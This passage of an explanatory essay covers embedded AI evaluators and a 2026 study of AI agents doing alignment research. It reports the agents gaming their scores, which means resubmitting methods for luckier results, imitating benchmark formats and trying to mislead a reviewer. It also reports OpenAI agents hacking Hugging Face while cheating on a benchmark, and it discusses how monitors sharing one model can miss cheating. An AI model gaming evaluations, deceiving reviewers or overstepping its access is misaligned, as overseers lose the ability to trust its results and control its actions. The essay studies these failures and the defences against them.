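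| Main safeguard or limit | METR can say publicly that it thinks the cuts are excessive | Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can say when OpenAI declined |

Anthropic has therefore done most of what it promised, but only for one evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only organisation in the top of three tiers, and that evaluators in the lowest tier still need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has done less. Thezvi welcomes its choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI is giving them access to some internal resources, not the employee-level access that Altman pledged. That seems right on the published terms, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and may go further.

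Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that the METR team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. This is one consultant's opinion, but a small team can easily miss a rare fault, as can a small sample in the audit of closed actions. Both companies could test whether their evaluators find a known fault planted in the records or in an internal model.

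Funding for embedded evaluators remains unsettled. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support these evaluators, including who should fund them and how to protect their independence. If the proposal follows the Gujarat model, the companies would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the evaluator.

### When AI agents do the safety research

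AI systems now do some safety research, and they too game their scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the job of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes and received a score.

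The researchers expected cheating and combined several defences:

1. A separate evaluator scored the trained models. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test items.
2. One further benchmark stayed completely hidden. The agents' instructions never mentioned it, and the operating system blocked access to its data.
3. A method failed, whatever its safety score, if it clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.
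4. Before seeing any result, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't change afterwards.
5. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Any change to the code required new approval.

They also combined scores in a way that kept an agent from winning by doing very well on the easy benchmarks and ignoring the rest. For each of three to five benchmarks, they calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%, so it ranks below one that closes 50% on all three.

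The best-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. This is decent evidence for using several tests and keeping one secret. The agents also kept improving when given only scores and a description of the problem, which is relevant to the complaint that secret tests deny people feedback. Human engineers can't try 150 methods in two days, so they would probably miss seeing the test items more.

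#### How the agents cheated

After the runs, another monitor read the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every case the monitor flagged. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating, and some involved more than one kind. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10, the agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. In 8, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan.

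Only the resubmissions worked, and only one of them reached the top three for its problem. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Resubmitting inflates a score for the same reason that publishing the best of several private tests did in Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in their main comparison with human researchers, because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150.

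The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor noticed. Planting examples of cheating would help show how much the monitor misses. The agents, the code monitor and the final reviewer all ran on the same model, so they may also share blind spots.

A hidden test's reliability depends on how well its data and scoring are secured. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring or get at the hidden data. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI's agents went further and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

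All these defences also require a score that somebody can check. A hidden benchmark, for example, needs questions with known answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks whose results are hard to judge, such as deciding whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe. An agent could get these wrong without intending to deceive, and if its human and AI reviewers make the same mistake, everyone will be confident in a false conclusion.
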